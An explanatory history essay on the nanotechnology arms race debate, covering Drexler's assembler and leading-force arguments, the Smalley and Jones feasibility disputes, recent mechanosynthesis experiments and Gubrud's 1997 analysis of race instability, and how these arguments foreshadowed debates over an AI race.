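# How the nanotechnology arms race debate prefigured AI race arguments

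## Molecular manufacturing and the people who worried about it

Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of products, including weapons, by machines that position molecules precisely enough to control where each chemical bond forms. No such machine exists. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which also warned that the first state to succeed could overpower the rest. Over the next two decades, a small circle of engineers, physicists, economists and futurists argued about how fast the race that might follow would run, whether it could stay peaceful, and whether a responsible country ought to win it or try to stop it. Several of them later moved on to artificial intelligence and helped found the study of its risks. People who argue today about an AI race, between companies or between the United States and China, often reason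 in similar ways. Some of that reasoning came from the nanotechnology debate, though some may have arisen independently.

### What an assembler was supposed to do

A chemist normally works with trillions of molecules at once, choosing the temperature, pressure and solvent so that most of their random collisions give the right product. Drexler proposed placing molecules individually instead. A tool would hold one reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on a workpiece and press until a bond formed, then repeat the process with the next molecule at the next spot. This is called mechanosynthesis. Drexler's assembler was a molecule-sized machine that would work this way under computer control and could build many things, including other assemblers. The ribosome, the particle in living cells that links amino acids into proteins following genetic instructions, was an existence proof of sorts.

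Drexler at first called all this nanotechnology, but the term took on a broader meaning. The United States' National Nanotechnology Initiative, set up in 2000, defined the field as the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) recounts how that definition came to include fine powders and coatings that have nothing to do with assemblers. Drexler switched to "molecular manufacturing". Other writers use "atomically precise manufacturing" to mean much the same thing.

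The race argument rests on self-replication. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints Drexler's illustration of how fast replicators could multiply. A replicator of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second would copy itself in a thousand seconds. Because every copy would also build copies, the number would double every thousand seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings would produce more than 68 billion replicators, compared with 36 copies if only the original did the building, and in less than a day the replicators would weigh a ton.

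Drexler's later designs replaced the swarm with a nanofactory, a desktop-sized plant in which conveyors and fixed arms join small parts into larger ones. It could still build more nanofactories. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the field around 2015, Drexler projected in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) that a one-kilogram object could be made in under 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, and that production equipment could double itself in the same time. Seventeen such doublings fit into two days and would turn one kilogram of factory into 131 tonnes, given enough energy and raw material.

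Public alarm settled on "grey goo", Drexler's phrase for runaway replicators that consume the living world. He later concluded that it could not happen by accident and that someone would have to design it deliberately. A short replication time, which is how long a self-copying production system takes to double, would be enough for an arms race even without grey goo. A state that wants a bigger navy today has to find shipyards, welders and special steel, and its rivals can watch it do so for years. A state with nanofactories would first copy the factories, then use them all to make weapons from common elements. Open Philanthropy adds that such factories could build prototypes on the spot, which would speed up weapon design as well as production, and names drones and uranium-enrichment centrifuges as worrying products. Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology,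 suggested to Open Philanthropy's reviewers that one nation might use force to keep another from getting the technology.

### The dispute over feasibility

Molecular manufacturing would matter militarily only if the chemistry worked, and Richard Smalley thought it would not. Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), had credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters between Drexler and Smalley in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

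Smalley first argued that to steer a reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the reacting site. Its many fingers would be too fat to fit there and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a machine need only place the whole molecule. Smalley then argued instead that such precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme, that enzymes need a liquid around them, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. A robot arm that pushes two molecules together will get a reaction, he wrote, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler held that controlling position would be enough to prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules that never meet cannot react. He predicted millions of operations a second with the reliability of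 digital switching.

Smalley also feared that talk of dangers would make nanotechnology lose public support. Drexler thought that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament", and that wrongly dismissing it as impossible was therefore a security risk.

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, made a more careful case against Drexler in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). Jones granted that rigid molecular machines break no physical law, but argued that they would be very hard to engineer. At ordinary temperatures, surrounding molecules constantly shake parts that small, and surfaces stick to whatever they touch, which makes close tolerances and sliding joints difficult to achieve. Cells work under these conditions because evolution built them from soft parts that exploit the shaking. Jones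 therefore ranked Drexler's route as the least likely to succeed and expected faster progress from using or imitating biological components.

Official reviews did little to settle whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, was dismissive, but Open Philanthropy found that only two of its pages discussed molecular manufacturing. Those pages relied on the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper that Drexler co-wrote and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them to predict speed, error rates or range of products.

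Experiments have since changed the argument. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method from the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a surface. The Ottawa group reversed this arrangement by standing tall molecules upright on a surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule is both the probe that images the chip and the tool that alters it. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used tools that each carry a pair of carbon atoms. They stripped hydrogen from the chosen spot on the chip, lined up a tool beneath it, cut the voltage to zero and brought the two together in steps of 50 trillionths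 of a metre until a bond formed. When they pulled back, the carbon stayed on the chip. By doing this nine times, they drew an X of 18 carbon atoms. In a second series they built short carbon chains, and each step succeeded in 84 to 97 percent of attempts.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the result depends heavily on the tool and the surface. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often removed a silicon atom instead. After the team replaced one of the tool's germanium atoms with carbon and shortened its legs, the tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

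Smalley was therefore wrong on the narrow point, because these reactions run in a vacuum without enzymes or water and mostly give the intended product. His suspicion that the list of workable reactions would be short has not yet been seriously tested, since the group has shown only a handful. Jones's objection also remains largely unanswered. Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 kelvin, about 269 degrees below zero Celsius, where the shaking he described almost vanishes, although the silicon removal also worked at 77 kelvin. These results are still very far from a factory. Each tool delivers its carbon only once. At 93 percent success per step, a run of a hundred steps would finish without a mistake less than once in a thousand tries, and Drexler's replicator had a billion atoms. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) judged that the technology does not exist and may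 not be feasible. That judgement still holds for manufacturing, though with less certainty than before.

### The circle

Freitas and Merkle, who had worked on assemblers for decades, helped write the Ottawa papers. Merkle was also a director of the Foresight Institute, the centre of the debate. Drexler and Christine Peterson, then married, founded it in Palo Alto in 1986 to prepare society for the technology. According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), about 150 people came to its first conference in October 1989, and more than half of the talks covered subjects such as policy, social consequences, the theory of computation and Drexler's own ideas. Many mainstream chemists attended later meetings and mostly ignored the assemblers.

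The debate over molecular manufacturing included artificial intelligence from the start. Drexler was a research affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when he published *Engines of Creation*, which names "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" together as threats to life on Earth. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* reported some twenty years later that people at Foresight meetings had regularly discussed which of the two would arrive first, beginning with the first conference.

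A second meeting place was the Extropian mailing list, which began in the early 1990s. Its members were transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, and they regularly discussed nanotechnology. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, posted there. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, linked the list to Foresight, because revival would need something like molecular repair machines. Merkle was a director of the cryonics organisation Alcor, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute behind the list, later ran Alcor.

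In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, at first to build an AI before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations devoted to AI risk. Bostrom and Peterson, Foresight's co-founder, both joined its board of advisers. People in such a small circle share ideas easily, and often without citing each other.

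### Two kinds of stability

Cold War strategists had already asked when a rivalry between armed states becomes dangerous, and they distinguished the risk of an arms buildup from the risk of war.

Arms race stability is a situation in which neither side gains much by building faster than the other. Suppose two states each keep enough missiles on submarines at sea to destroy the other after any attack. A hundred more missiles would give neither an advantage, so neither has to hurry. If one starts building a defence that could stop most missiles, the other must build more missiles to get through it, and an arms race begins.

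Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains much by striking first. Equal forces don't guarantee it. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. Whoever fires first can destroy all 100 enemy missiles with 20 of its own and still have 80 left, so in a crisis each government has a strong reason to shoot before the other does. With one warhead per missile that reason disappears, because an attacker that fired everything would destroy 50 silos and have nothing left to face the other 50 missiles.

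Molecular manufacturing threatens the first kind of stability because, with a replication time under three hours, a rival that started one day late would face a production base several hundred times the size of its own.

### What counts as a documented transfer

Writers on nanotechnology knew this nuclear thinking well. In his 2003 letters, Drexler compared his studies to the chain-reaction calculations that preceded the Manhattan Project. In a 1997 paper on the Foresight Institute's website, Mark Gubrud proposed arms control and verification "to maintain stability". Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology opened IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) with mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would perish.

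Writers on AI also know the history of nuclear strategy. One who warns that a state falling behind might strike before its rival finishes developing the technology may be drawing on Gubrud or directly on the strategists of the 1960s, and readers can seldom tell which from the wording. Both debates could have taken their arguments from nuclear strategy, so a resemblance between them is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

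Better evidence comes in three forms: a citation of the nanotechnology literature in a work on AI, an author's own account of where an idea came from, or one person's writings on both technologies. An idea with such evidence behind it is a documented transfer, provided the evidence concerns that particular idea. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson names Drexler as one of his heroes and as an inspiration for his own work on "ems", human minds copied onto computers. This documents Drexler's influence on how Hanson studies technology that does not exist yet, but does not by itself document an influence on arguments about races. Writings on both technologies are the weakest of the three forms, because a person can hold similar views on both and have taken them from a book about missiles. Drexler's later research has focused on AI risk, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*,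 so in his case one has to compare the arguments themselves. Where all such evidence is missing, a transfer may still have taken place, especially among people who shared a mailing list, but it can be called likely at most.

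## Drexler, 1986: the first state to build an assembler could overpower the rest

*Engines of Creation* is mostly a hopeful book about cheap goods, spaceflight and the repair of ageing bodies. In chapters 11 and 12, Drexler turned to war and politics and set out who should develop assemblers first and what they should do with their lead. He wrote in the last years of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was the United States' obvious rival.

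### How a small lead becomes an overwhelming one

Drexler's argument starts with production. He pointed out that a ton of replicators could make a ton of something else about as fast as it could copy itself, since only the program would have to change. Waste heat would limit the speed, because assemblers that laid down a metre of solid material in a day would give off enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks. He therefore proposed that small machines make building blocks elsewhere and larger ones stack them.

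Fast production is of little military use without weapon designs, which usually take years because engineers have to build prototypes, break them and start again. Drexler thought molecular engineers could do much of this work before any assembler existed, an approach he called design-ahead. He argued that although scientists cannot know in advance what they will discover, engineers only have to show that a design is good enough. The designer of a suspension bridge does not need to know exactly what load would snap a cable, as long as the cable is clearly stronger than necessary.

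Drexler's historical example was Leonardo da Vinci, who drew ball bearings about three centuries before anyone could make them well enough to use. Those drawings were sound because Leonardo understood geometry and levers, but his flying machines would never have flown because nobody yet understood aerodynamics. Drexler put assemblers in the same class as the ball bearings. Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and bonds, and atoms come ready-made and identical, so engineers could test a machine in software long before they could build it. Competing companies and governments would have strong reasons to start early, and they could build years of stored designs almost as soon as the first assembler worked.

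Drexler called the group that first develops assemblers the leading force. He expected it to be an organisation controlled by one or more governments. It would have designs ready and could mass-produce them in days, while everyone else still depended on ordinary factories. This would probably give it a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage". Bostrom later called a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage. The advantage would be temporary because others would eventually build assemblers too. Drexler expected the leading force to foresee this and, if it doubted that it would win an arms race, to use its strength to keep opponents from catching up.

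Design-ahead supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because rivals can also design ahead, and a rival with finished designs lacks only the assembler. The leader's advantage lasts only until a rival builds one. With a two-year lead it would have time to think, but with a two-week lead it would have to decide within those two weeks whether to use its advantage or lose it.

### The same argument for AI

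Drexler applied these arguments to AI as well. The section of chapter 5 headed "The AI Race" lists the programmes of the day: a ten-year Japanese plan worth $850 million, a five-year American one worth $600 million, and a $100 million Soviet effort. The Pentagon hoped the American programme would produce machines that could help manage battles. Drexler wrote that an AI that could do engineering might give one side "a sudden, massive lead". He argued that stopping the research in one country would at most let another take the lead, and that stopping it everywhere and for good would require a world state of immense power. He found that prospect horrifying, given past abuses by merely national governments.

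The lead would grow because AI systems would help build better AI systems. Drexler began with EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat at Stanford that worked from rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules by which it judged other rules. Lenat used it to design fleets for a naval war game and won the American championship in 1981 and 1982, although he put his own share of the credit at about 60 percent. Drexler expected EURISKO's successors to bring the assembler closer by designing molecular machines. Assemblers would then build much faster computers, and AI engineers running on those computers would improve every technology, including their own hardware, up to the limits set by physics.

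Drexler was less sure of the route to AI than of the route to assemblers. He thought assemblers needed only known physics, while programming a truly intelligent machine would need new science. As a fallback, he proposed using molecular machines to map a brain cell by cell, so that engineers could copy it without understanding it. AI came first, on ordinary silicon chips and without any copied brains. Drexler had already made the race argument for both technologies in one book, so he did not carry it over from nanotechnology to AI. Whether later writers on AI took it from him is a separate question.

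### Why an oppressive state must not lead

In Chapter 12, Drexler considered ways to avoid the race and rejected nearly all of them. He argued that a researcher who refuses to take part changes nothing, because others carry on. He also argued that a campaign against the research can succeed only in countries where the public has power, so its greatest possible success would hand the lead to a more repressive government.

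Drexler took the comparison with nuclear disarmament seriously. A country without nuclear weapons can still resist an enemy that has them, since bombs can destroy a city but cannot occupy or govern it. He thought resistance to assemblers and AI would fail, even from "a nation of Gandhis". In chapter 13 he added that totalitarian states with this technology would need neither workers nor soldiers and might get rid of most of their people, whereas present-day tyrants still need people to work and fight for them.

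Drexler thought an international ban was more promising but almost impossible to enforce. Nuclear weapons require particular isotopes of rare metals, which gives inspectors something to look for. Ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw a line. Each step would also bring medical, military and commercial benefits. Because replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible, a government could never be sure that no laboratory elsewhere was close to a breakthrough. Imposing a ban by force would mean conquering states with nuclear weapons.

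A balance of power had kept some sort of peace for forty years, but during those years a country could fall several years behind in technology and still defend itself. Drexler wrote that with fast replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

Drexler saw advantages in joint development with the Soviet Union. He thought it might be easier to arrange than arms control, because engineers would work towards a shared goal in the shared language of mathematics, and the two countries had already flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Verifying a ban would also require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories so closely that the two sides might as well cooperate. But he objected that equality would not make them safe, since two gunmen with weapons drawn are evenly matched and the one who shoots first still wins. Cooperation might end the arms race without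 improving what Cold War strategists called crisis stability.

Drexler argued that a secret, all-out Western programme would also fail, because Soviet intelligence would find out about it, fear a decisive weapon and perhaps recommend an attack while there was still time. The democracies therefore had to keep their lead while looking as unthreatening as possible. The lead had to be "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because a leading state that expected to lose the race might panic. The democracies should avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory, explain openly what they were building, and offer the Soviet Union a part in it.

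This was the debate's first argument for a defensive monopoly, meaning sole control of a dangerous technology, justified as the way to stop others from misusing it. Drexler expected the leading force to prevent rivals from catching up, but he also wanted it to leave foreign governments in charge at home. Those governments could then build their own laboratories, and the leader could stop them only by breaking the promise of self-rule that was supposed to keep the peace.

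### Ways to buy time

Even a well-meaning leader would face a dangerous period because, Drexler argued, a dangerous replicator would be much easier to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Building the defence would also require assemblers, so the weapon would become possible first. Most of chapter 11's proposals are ways of getting through this period.

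One of Drexler's proposals was to give the public limited assemblers, which would make houses, computers or toothbrushes but could not copy themselves without limit or accept new programs. People who could have almost any product they wanted would have less reason to steal unrestricted assemblers or develop their own. Scientists and inventors would need more freedom, so Drexler designed a sealed assembler laboratory for them, about the size of a thumb. Its central workspace was no wider than a human hair but had room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, a diamond shell and a small incendiary charge surrounded the workspace, and the charge would destroy the contents if anyone broke in. An engineer could build anything inside, even a voracious replicator, but could get only information out.

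That last provision is a weakness. Anyone who tested a replicator in a sealed laboratory would leave with a proven design, harmless only until somebody acquired an unrestricted assembler. Drexler wanted hobbyists, engineers and AI systems to compete in these laboratories at designing attacks and defences. Their competition would produce better defences, but also a large collection of tested weapons.

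Drexler also suggested that the leading force destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers. It might divide the work so that nobody knew more than a small part, then throw away the designs of the early protein machines once better machines had replaced them. He thought this would slow imitators but not stop them, because people would keep trying out of a desire for power and some would eventually succeed.

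Only detailed policing of the whole world could permanently prevent independent development, but Drexler rejected it. If anything like a modern government ran it, he wrote, it would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". He also doubted that anyone could stay perfectly vigilant forever.

Drexler's proposed lasting defence was the active shield, an automatic system modelled on white blood cells. Nanomachines spread through the protected area would recognise dangerous replicators and destroy them. He called it active to distinguish it from a wall, which a determined attacker can always study and breach. Engineers would develop it against simulated and real attacks in sealed laboratories, then test it in Earth-like surroundings in space.

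In chapter 12 he extended the idea to nuclear missiles. The space-based defences being discussed in the 1980s worried him because a weapon that can shoot down missiles can also shoot down the other side's satellites. He proposed a system that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, would be unable to tell whose they were, and would take no daily orders from any general. It would protect both sides without threatening either, much as a mountain range once did. Foreign inspectors could check the design and the main steps of construction.

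A shield against replicators would be harder to make neutral than a shield against missiles. A missile launch is easy to see, and a launch of a thousand missiles has no peaceful purpose. A shield that had to find microscopic weapons among soil, bacteria and legitimate nanomachines would need to examine nearly everything, and whoever wrote its rules would decide what counted as a weapon. That comes close to the universal policing that Drexler had just rejected.

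### A million years of engineering in one

Drexler was confident that shields would work partly because automated engineers could develop them so quickly. If the leading force had these engineers a year before anyone else, and they worked a million times faster than people, it could put a million years' worth of engineering into its shields.

Drexler got the factor of a million by comparing brains with electronics. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, take thousandths of a second to respond, and the experimental electronic switches of the time were a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel a million times faster. Drexler used the smaller ratio. He then imagined a computer built like a brain in a sapphire block the size of a coffee mug. It would draw 15 megawatts and heat three tons of cooling water a minute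 to near boiling point. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer working eight hours a day for a year.

The last figure is consistent with the rest, since eight hours a day for a year comes to about 10.5 million seconds, and a machine a million times faster would need 10.5 seconds. That speed also explains why Drexler thought one day's delay might be fatal, because in a day the machine would do about 2,700 years of continuous human thought.

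In one year, a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human would do the work of about three million engineers, a workforce that a superpower could hope to assemble. The machine's speed matters because engineers build on earlier results. It might go through ten thousand successive generations of a design in that year, which three million people could not do.

The leading force could develop a shield in one year only if every step ran as fast as its thinking. Drexler knew that experiments would slow the work, but he argued that molecular parts are uniform enough for engineers to calculate most results, and that tiny apparatus would take minutes to build and could run a million tests side by side. This is plausible for a computer component, but a shield would have to work in oceans, forests and human bodies, among organisms that nobody designed, and some of its failures might appear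 only after months of use. The trials Drexler wanted to run in space would take place in ordinary time, so the leading force would get at most one year of field tests, even if it fitted a million years of thought into that year.

More thought would help only if a good defence can beat a good attack. Drexler argued that it can, because cells defend themselves against viruses, bodies against bacteria and societies against criminals, and because defenders fight on home ground, with stockpiles and prepared positions. He admitted that such defences had often failed. The living world recovers from these failures because each one kills an individual or at worst a species, but a replicator able to consume the biosphere might need to get past the defences only once.

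### What safety depends on

Drexler thought nobody could predict how an open-ended arms race between two powers with assemblers would turn out, and he did not claim that shields could hold off an equal power. He expected his shields to work because the leading force would have prevented such a race, so they would face only what an attacker could collect in secret inside the protected territory. The shields therefore depend on the monopoly and cannot replace it, at least until designers have found the best defence that physics allows.

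Everyone's safety would therefore depend on the leader having a long enough head start and behaving well with it. Drexler began by assuming the good behaviour, asking readers to imagine making policy for the leading force as "the good guys, attempting to be wise". He returned to the problem in chapter 12, where he called for checks and balances, public scrutiny and protection for free speech on technical subjects. He also took up a proposal by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz for public hearings on disputed technical facts, in which each side could cross-examine the other before a neutral panel. The questions he had in mind included whether a replicator was safe and whether people could trust an AI system.

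Drexler's main reassurance was that democratic governments could already destroy continents and imprison their citizens, and that people lived with this because such governments were "fairly tame and stable". They are tame partly because they depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate. He saw that assemblers and AI would free a dictator from that dependence. They would also free an elected government from it, and laws and a free press would have to make up for the lost restraint.

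### 1991: defences that come too late

Drexler returned to the subject in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book he wrote with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit as the Cold War was ending. In its twelfth chapter, they called an arms race in nanotechnology "terrifying and to be avoided at almost any cost". They wrote that molecular manufacturing would cut the time between a working weapon and mass production to a few days, even without machines that copied themselves, because a factory could expand without them. Drexler (2006) went further in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, where he called his original tiny replicators needlessly complex and inefficient.

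The three again argued against trying to stop the technology, this time explaining in more detail how an attempt would go wrong. A moderately successful campaign would push the work out of universities and into company and military laboratories. A more successful one would leave only classified programmes, so fear of an arms race would have helped to cause one. They noted that at least seven countries had set off nuclear explosions by then, although governments had seldom helped one another do it. But seven countries in 46 years is a slow spread, and export controls may deserve some of the credit. Their better argument is that chemistry has no equivalent of enriched uranium that a supplier could withhold.

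They put their hopes in joint research, in which scientists from rival countries would inspect each other's work by doing it together. Regulation would allow time to build protective systems, a task they described as the hardest in the book.

The final chapter, published online as Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, contains four short scenarios. In the first, everyone welcomes nanotechnology unreservedly until a military research group builds a replicator that eats everything. In another, democracies ban it and secret programmes multiply. The chapter describes both as absurd, or hopefully so. The other two are more serious.

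One scenario is a race between allies. Japan, prosperous and resentful of foreign hostility, builds the first molecular manipulator in a government laboratory and keeps the method secret. This hardly slows the others. A French laboratory succeeds by a different route, and the United States follows a year later with Pentagon money. Military strategists play out wars on paper and are alarmed to keep finding ways for the most advanced power to strike all the others first without risk to itself, while "defenses seem possible in principle, but not in time." No government is especially hostile, but military planners have to prepare for what their rivals could do, whatever those rivals intend. Trade quarrels keep the work secret, the technology develops into weapons for surprise attack, and the story breaks off with negotiators and weapons designers in a close race.

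This scenario undermines the 1986 plan, in which the leading force would use its lead to build shields. Here the lead is long enough to launch an attack but too short to build shields. The race also needs no tyrant, since it begins among democracies that have long been allies. The later work adds a step missing from the 1986 book. A country with molecular manufacturing could build military equipment a thousand times more cheaply than its opponents, which would make even a leak-proof missile shield look practical. With such a shield, it would no longer be deterred by its rivals' nuclear weapons.

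In the hopeful scenario, the same three powers trade freely and publish their results, so it makes little difference which of them builds the first assembler. Classified programmes fall behind because their scientists cannot discuss their work with outsiders. The industrial democracies together hold the decisive lead and use Cold War export controls to keep critical technology from the remaining dictators. Because they hold the defensive monopoly as a group, they are not tempted to race one another. This works only while every country close to the lead belongs to the group, and the previous chapter had already mentioned visitors from China asking about nanotechnology.

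## Gubrud, 1997: why a race between equals would be unstable

Drexler's plan required one group to get far enough ahead to build defences before anyone could challenge it. Mark Gubrud, then in the physics department of the University of Maryland, doubted that anyone would. He expected several states to develop molecular manufacturing at about the same time, and he thought a race between equals could end in war too. He made this case in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a poster at the Foresight Institute's fifth conference on molecular nanotechnology. He was not an established strategist, and according to ASU College of Law (2013), he did not finish his doctorate, in experimental physics, until 2010.

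Gubrud was responding to the Pentagon as much as to Drexler. After the 1991 war against Iraq, American planners spoke of a "revolution in military affairs" brought about by guided weapons, satellites and stealth aircraft, and proposed to stay ahead of any "peer competitor" that might appear between 2005 and 2025. Gubrud replied that Iraq's army was a technological generation behind and had no allies, so the victory showed nothing about a war between equals. He complained that people who imagine future weapons usually imagine that only their own side will have them.

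### Why nobody would get far ahead

In 1997 Gubrud saw no race, because nobody was close to building an assembler. He expected a race to begin when it became clear that a self-copying assembler could be built in, say, five years. The United States, Japan and Europe would lead, and Russia, China, India, Israel and others would join them.

Gubrud thought any lead would be short because developing a technology early is very expensive, and the price falls steeply as the supporting science matures. A country could gain a lead of a few years only at great expense, and states that could not afford a Manhattan Project would catch up soon afterwards for much less.

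Gubrud also doubted that the leading country would use its advantage. It would have at most a few years to choose between imposing a world order that kept competitors down and facing them as equals. Nuclear weapons would still deter an attack for much of that time, and he thought a democracy's leaders would shrink from an unprovoked war even against a large country that had lost its nuclear arms. History gives his view some support, since the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its bombs to stop the Soviet nuclear programme, although it had few of them.

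Gubrud still expected an arms race. The fear that a rival might gain a decisive lead would be enough to make a government join, and he called this fear the most compelling reason to expect a race. Joining would also be cheap, and he thought states were very unlikely to leave a large gap for long between the weapons they had and those they could easily make. One state would add a few, others would notice and add their own, and each increase would prompt another.

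Rivals who fear each other don't always race, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in the 1970s. But Gubrud argued that new weapons would appear too fast for diplomats, who might still be negotiating over one kind when the next arrived.

### What an hour's delay would cost

Gubrud suggested that the replication time might be as short as 15 minutes, much less than the 10,000 seconds in Drexler's *Nanosystems*. Suppose that two states begin with equal stocks of replicators, each stock doubles every T, and one state starts a time d after the other. Once both have started, the leader's stock has doubled d/T more times than the rival's, so the leader has 2^(d/T) times as many replicators.

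The ratio does not depend on t, so once both sides are growing, the leader's advantage is the same multiple after two hours as after eight. If forces double every 15 minutes (T) and the rival starts an hour late (d), the rival has missed four doublings and is behind by 16 to 1. Gubrud equated each lost generation of replicators with a two-to-one disadvantage in forces. He thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough to guarantee the success of a surprise attack. With the same doubling time, a rival that started half an hour late would be behind by 4 to 1.

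The result depends heavily on the replication time. If replication takes 10,000 seconds, an hour's delay gives the leader an advantage of only about 1.3 to 1.

The advantage lasts only while the leader can keep growing. Growth stops when a country runs short of matter or energy, which Gubrud thought could happen within hours. If two countries each start with one kilogram of replicators and can each support about a billion tonnes, the leader reaches that limit after 40 doublings, or ten hours. By then a rival one hour behind has about 69 million tonnes and is still doubling. The leader's advantage falls to 8 to 1 after 15 minutes and 4 to 1 after half an hour, and the two are level by the end of the hour. In general, a rival that is d behind catches up about d after the leader runs out of resources.

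The temptation to strike comes before that. In the first few hours the leader has many times more hardware than its rival but very little in total, and 16 kilograms of machines against one is no use for attacking a country. Its best opportunity comes as it reaches its limit and is gone an hour later. The rival can do the same calculation, so it knows when it is most exposed.

Real rivals would not be so evenly matched, and Gubrud thought this would make matters worse. A state that knew it had inferior resources or technology might start early and in secret, then feel it had to use its advantage before losing it. A superpower with a large older arsenal might attack a newcomer simply because the newcomer was building so fast.

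Governments would also have too little time to think. Gubrud recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's top military advisers wanted an immediate assault on the island, where the Soviet commander had orders to respond with tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy took days to decide on a blockade instead. With a 15-minute replication time, a government that deliberated for a day might find the whole buildup already finished.

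The fifteen-minute doubling time was a guess about mature technology. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need vats of fluid, special raw materials and more energy. The calculation also assumes equal starting stocks. A state that kept 16 kilograms of replicators in peacetime while its rival kept one could start an hour late and still be level. The easiest way to guard against a late start is therefore to keep a larger stock, which a rival could easily mistake for preparation to attack.

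### Fleets in close contact

Gubrud thought a nanotechnology arms race between equals might end in war, because the two sides' forces would be so close together that whoever struck first would have an advantage.

Gubrud's clearest cases were the oceans and space, which nobody owns. Missile submarines had made the Cold War more stable because neither side could find the other's. He expected tiny, cheap sensors to spread through the sea until nothing as large as a Trident submarine could hide. Small armed machines from both sides would fill the same water, and one side could send its machines an encrypted order to attack everywhere at the same instant. The other side might have programmed its machines to shoot back at the first sign of an ambush, but the alarm could travel no faster than light, so it might reach distant machines too late.

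The success of a surprise attack depends on whether the shots arrive before the alarm. Suppose that opposing machines in orbit are a kilometre apart and fire projectiles at a kilometre a second. Each shot takes a second, long enough for a radio signal to circle the Earth seven times, so nearly every machine would have warning. If the machines are a metre apart, a shot takes a thousandth of a second, and the alarm travels only 300 kilometres in that time. Reducing the spacing from a kilometre to a metre takes a billion times as many machines, because the spacing shrinks in all three dimensions. No ordinary arsenal could grow that much, but one that copies itself would need 30 doublings, or seven and a half hours at Gubrud's rate of one doubling every 15 minutes.

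In orbit, Gubrud added, beam weapons might strike at nearly the speed of light and leave no time for an alarm. Along land borders the forces would stay on their own sides, so the distance between them would not keep shrinking. But missiles faster than today's could deliver an enormous blow in the first minutes, so each government would be tempted to fire first. He also expected states to build defences underground, in case an enemy tunnelled beneath them. Settlers who hoped to escape into space would be no safer, since a war might target them first.

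A surprise attack at sea or in orbit would destroy the other side's forward machines but leave its territory, factories and missiles intact. If its machines could replicate in minutes, the victim could start replacing its losses at once. Gubrud recognized that the fighting might stay in the contested zones, but he expected such a war to spread, and he worried that the chance of containing it would let a commander persuade himself that an attack was safe.

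### What nuclear weapons would still do

Gubrud was ambivalent about nuclear deterrence. He described several ways in which a state with a long technological lead could escape it. Assembler-built machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days. Factories could produce interceptors in almost any number. Machines the size of small insects could enter a rival's territory and quietly disable its warheads. A state with all of these might disarm even the United States of the 1990s without suffering nuclear retaliation.

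Gubrud pointed out that these scenarios all assume the victim does not respond. A nuclear power falling behind could hide its warheads better and build many more. The world had made about 125,000 warheads since 1945, and stockpiles had peaked at close to 50,000. He estimated that a country with American resources could produce hundreds of thousands with conventional technology alone. Molecular manufacturing could raise the total to millions. Because radiation would probably damage nanomachines easily, states might also build weapons meant to contaminate whole regions.

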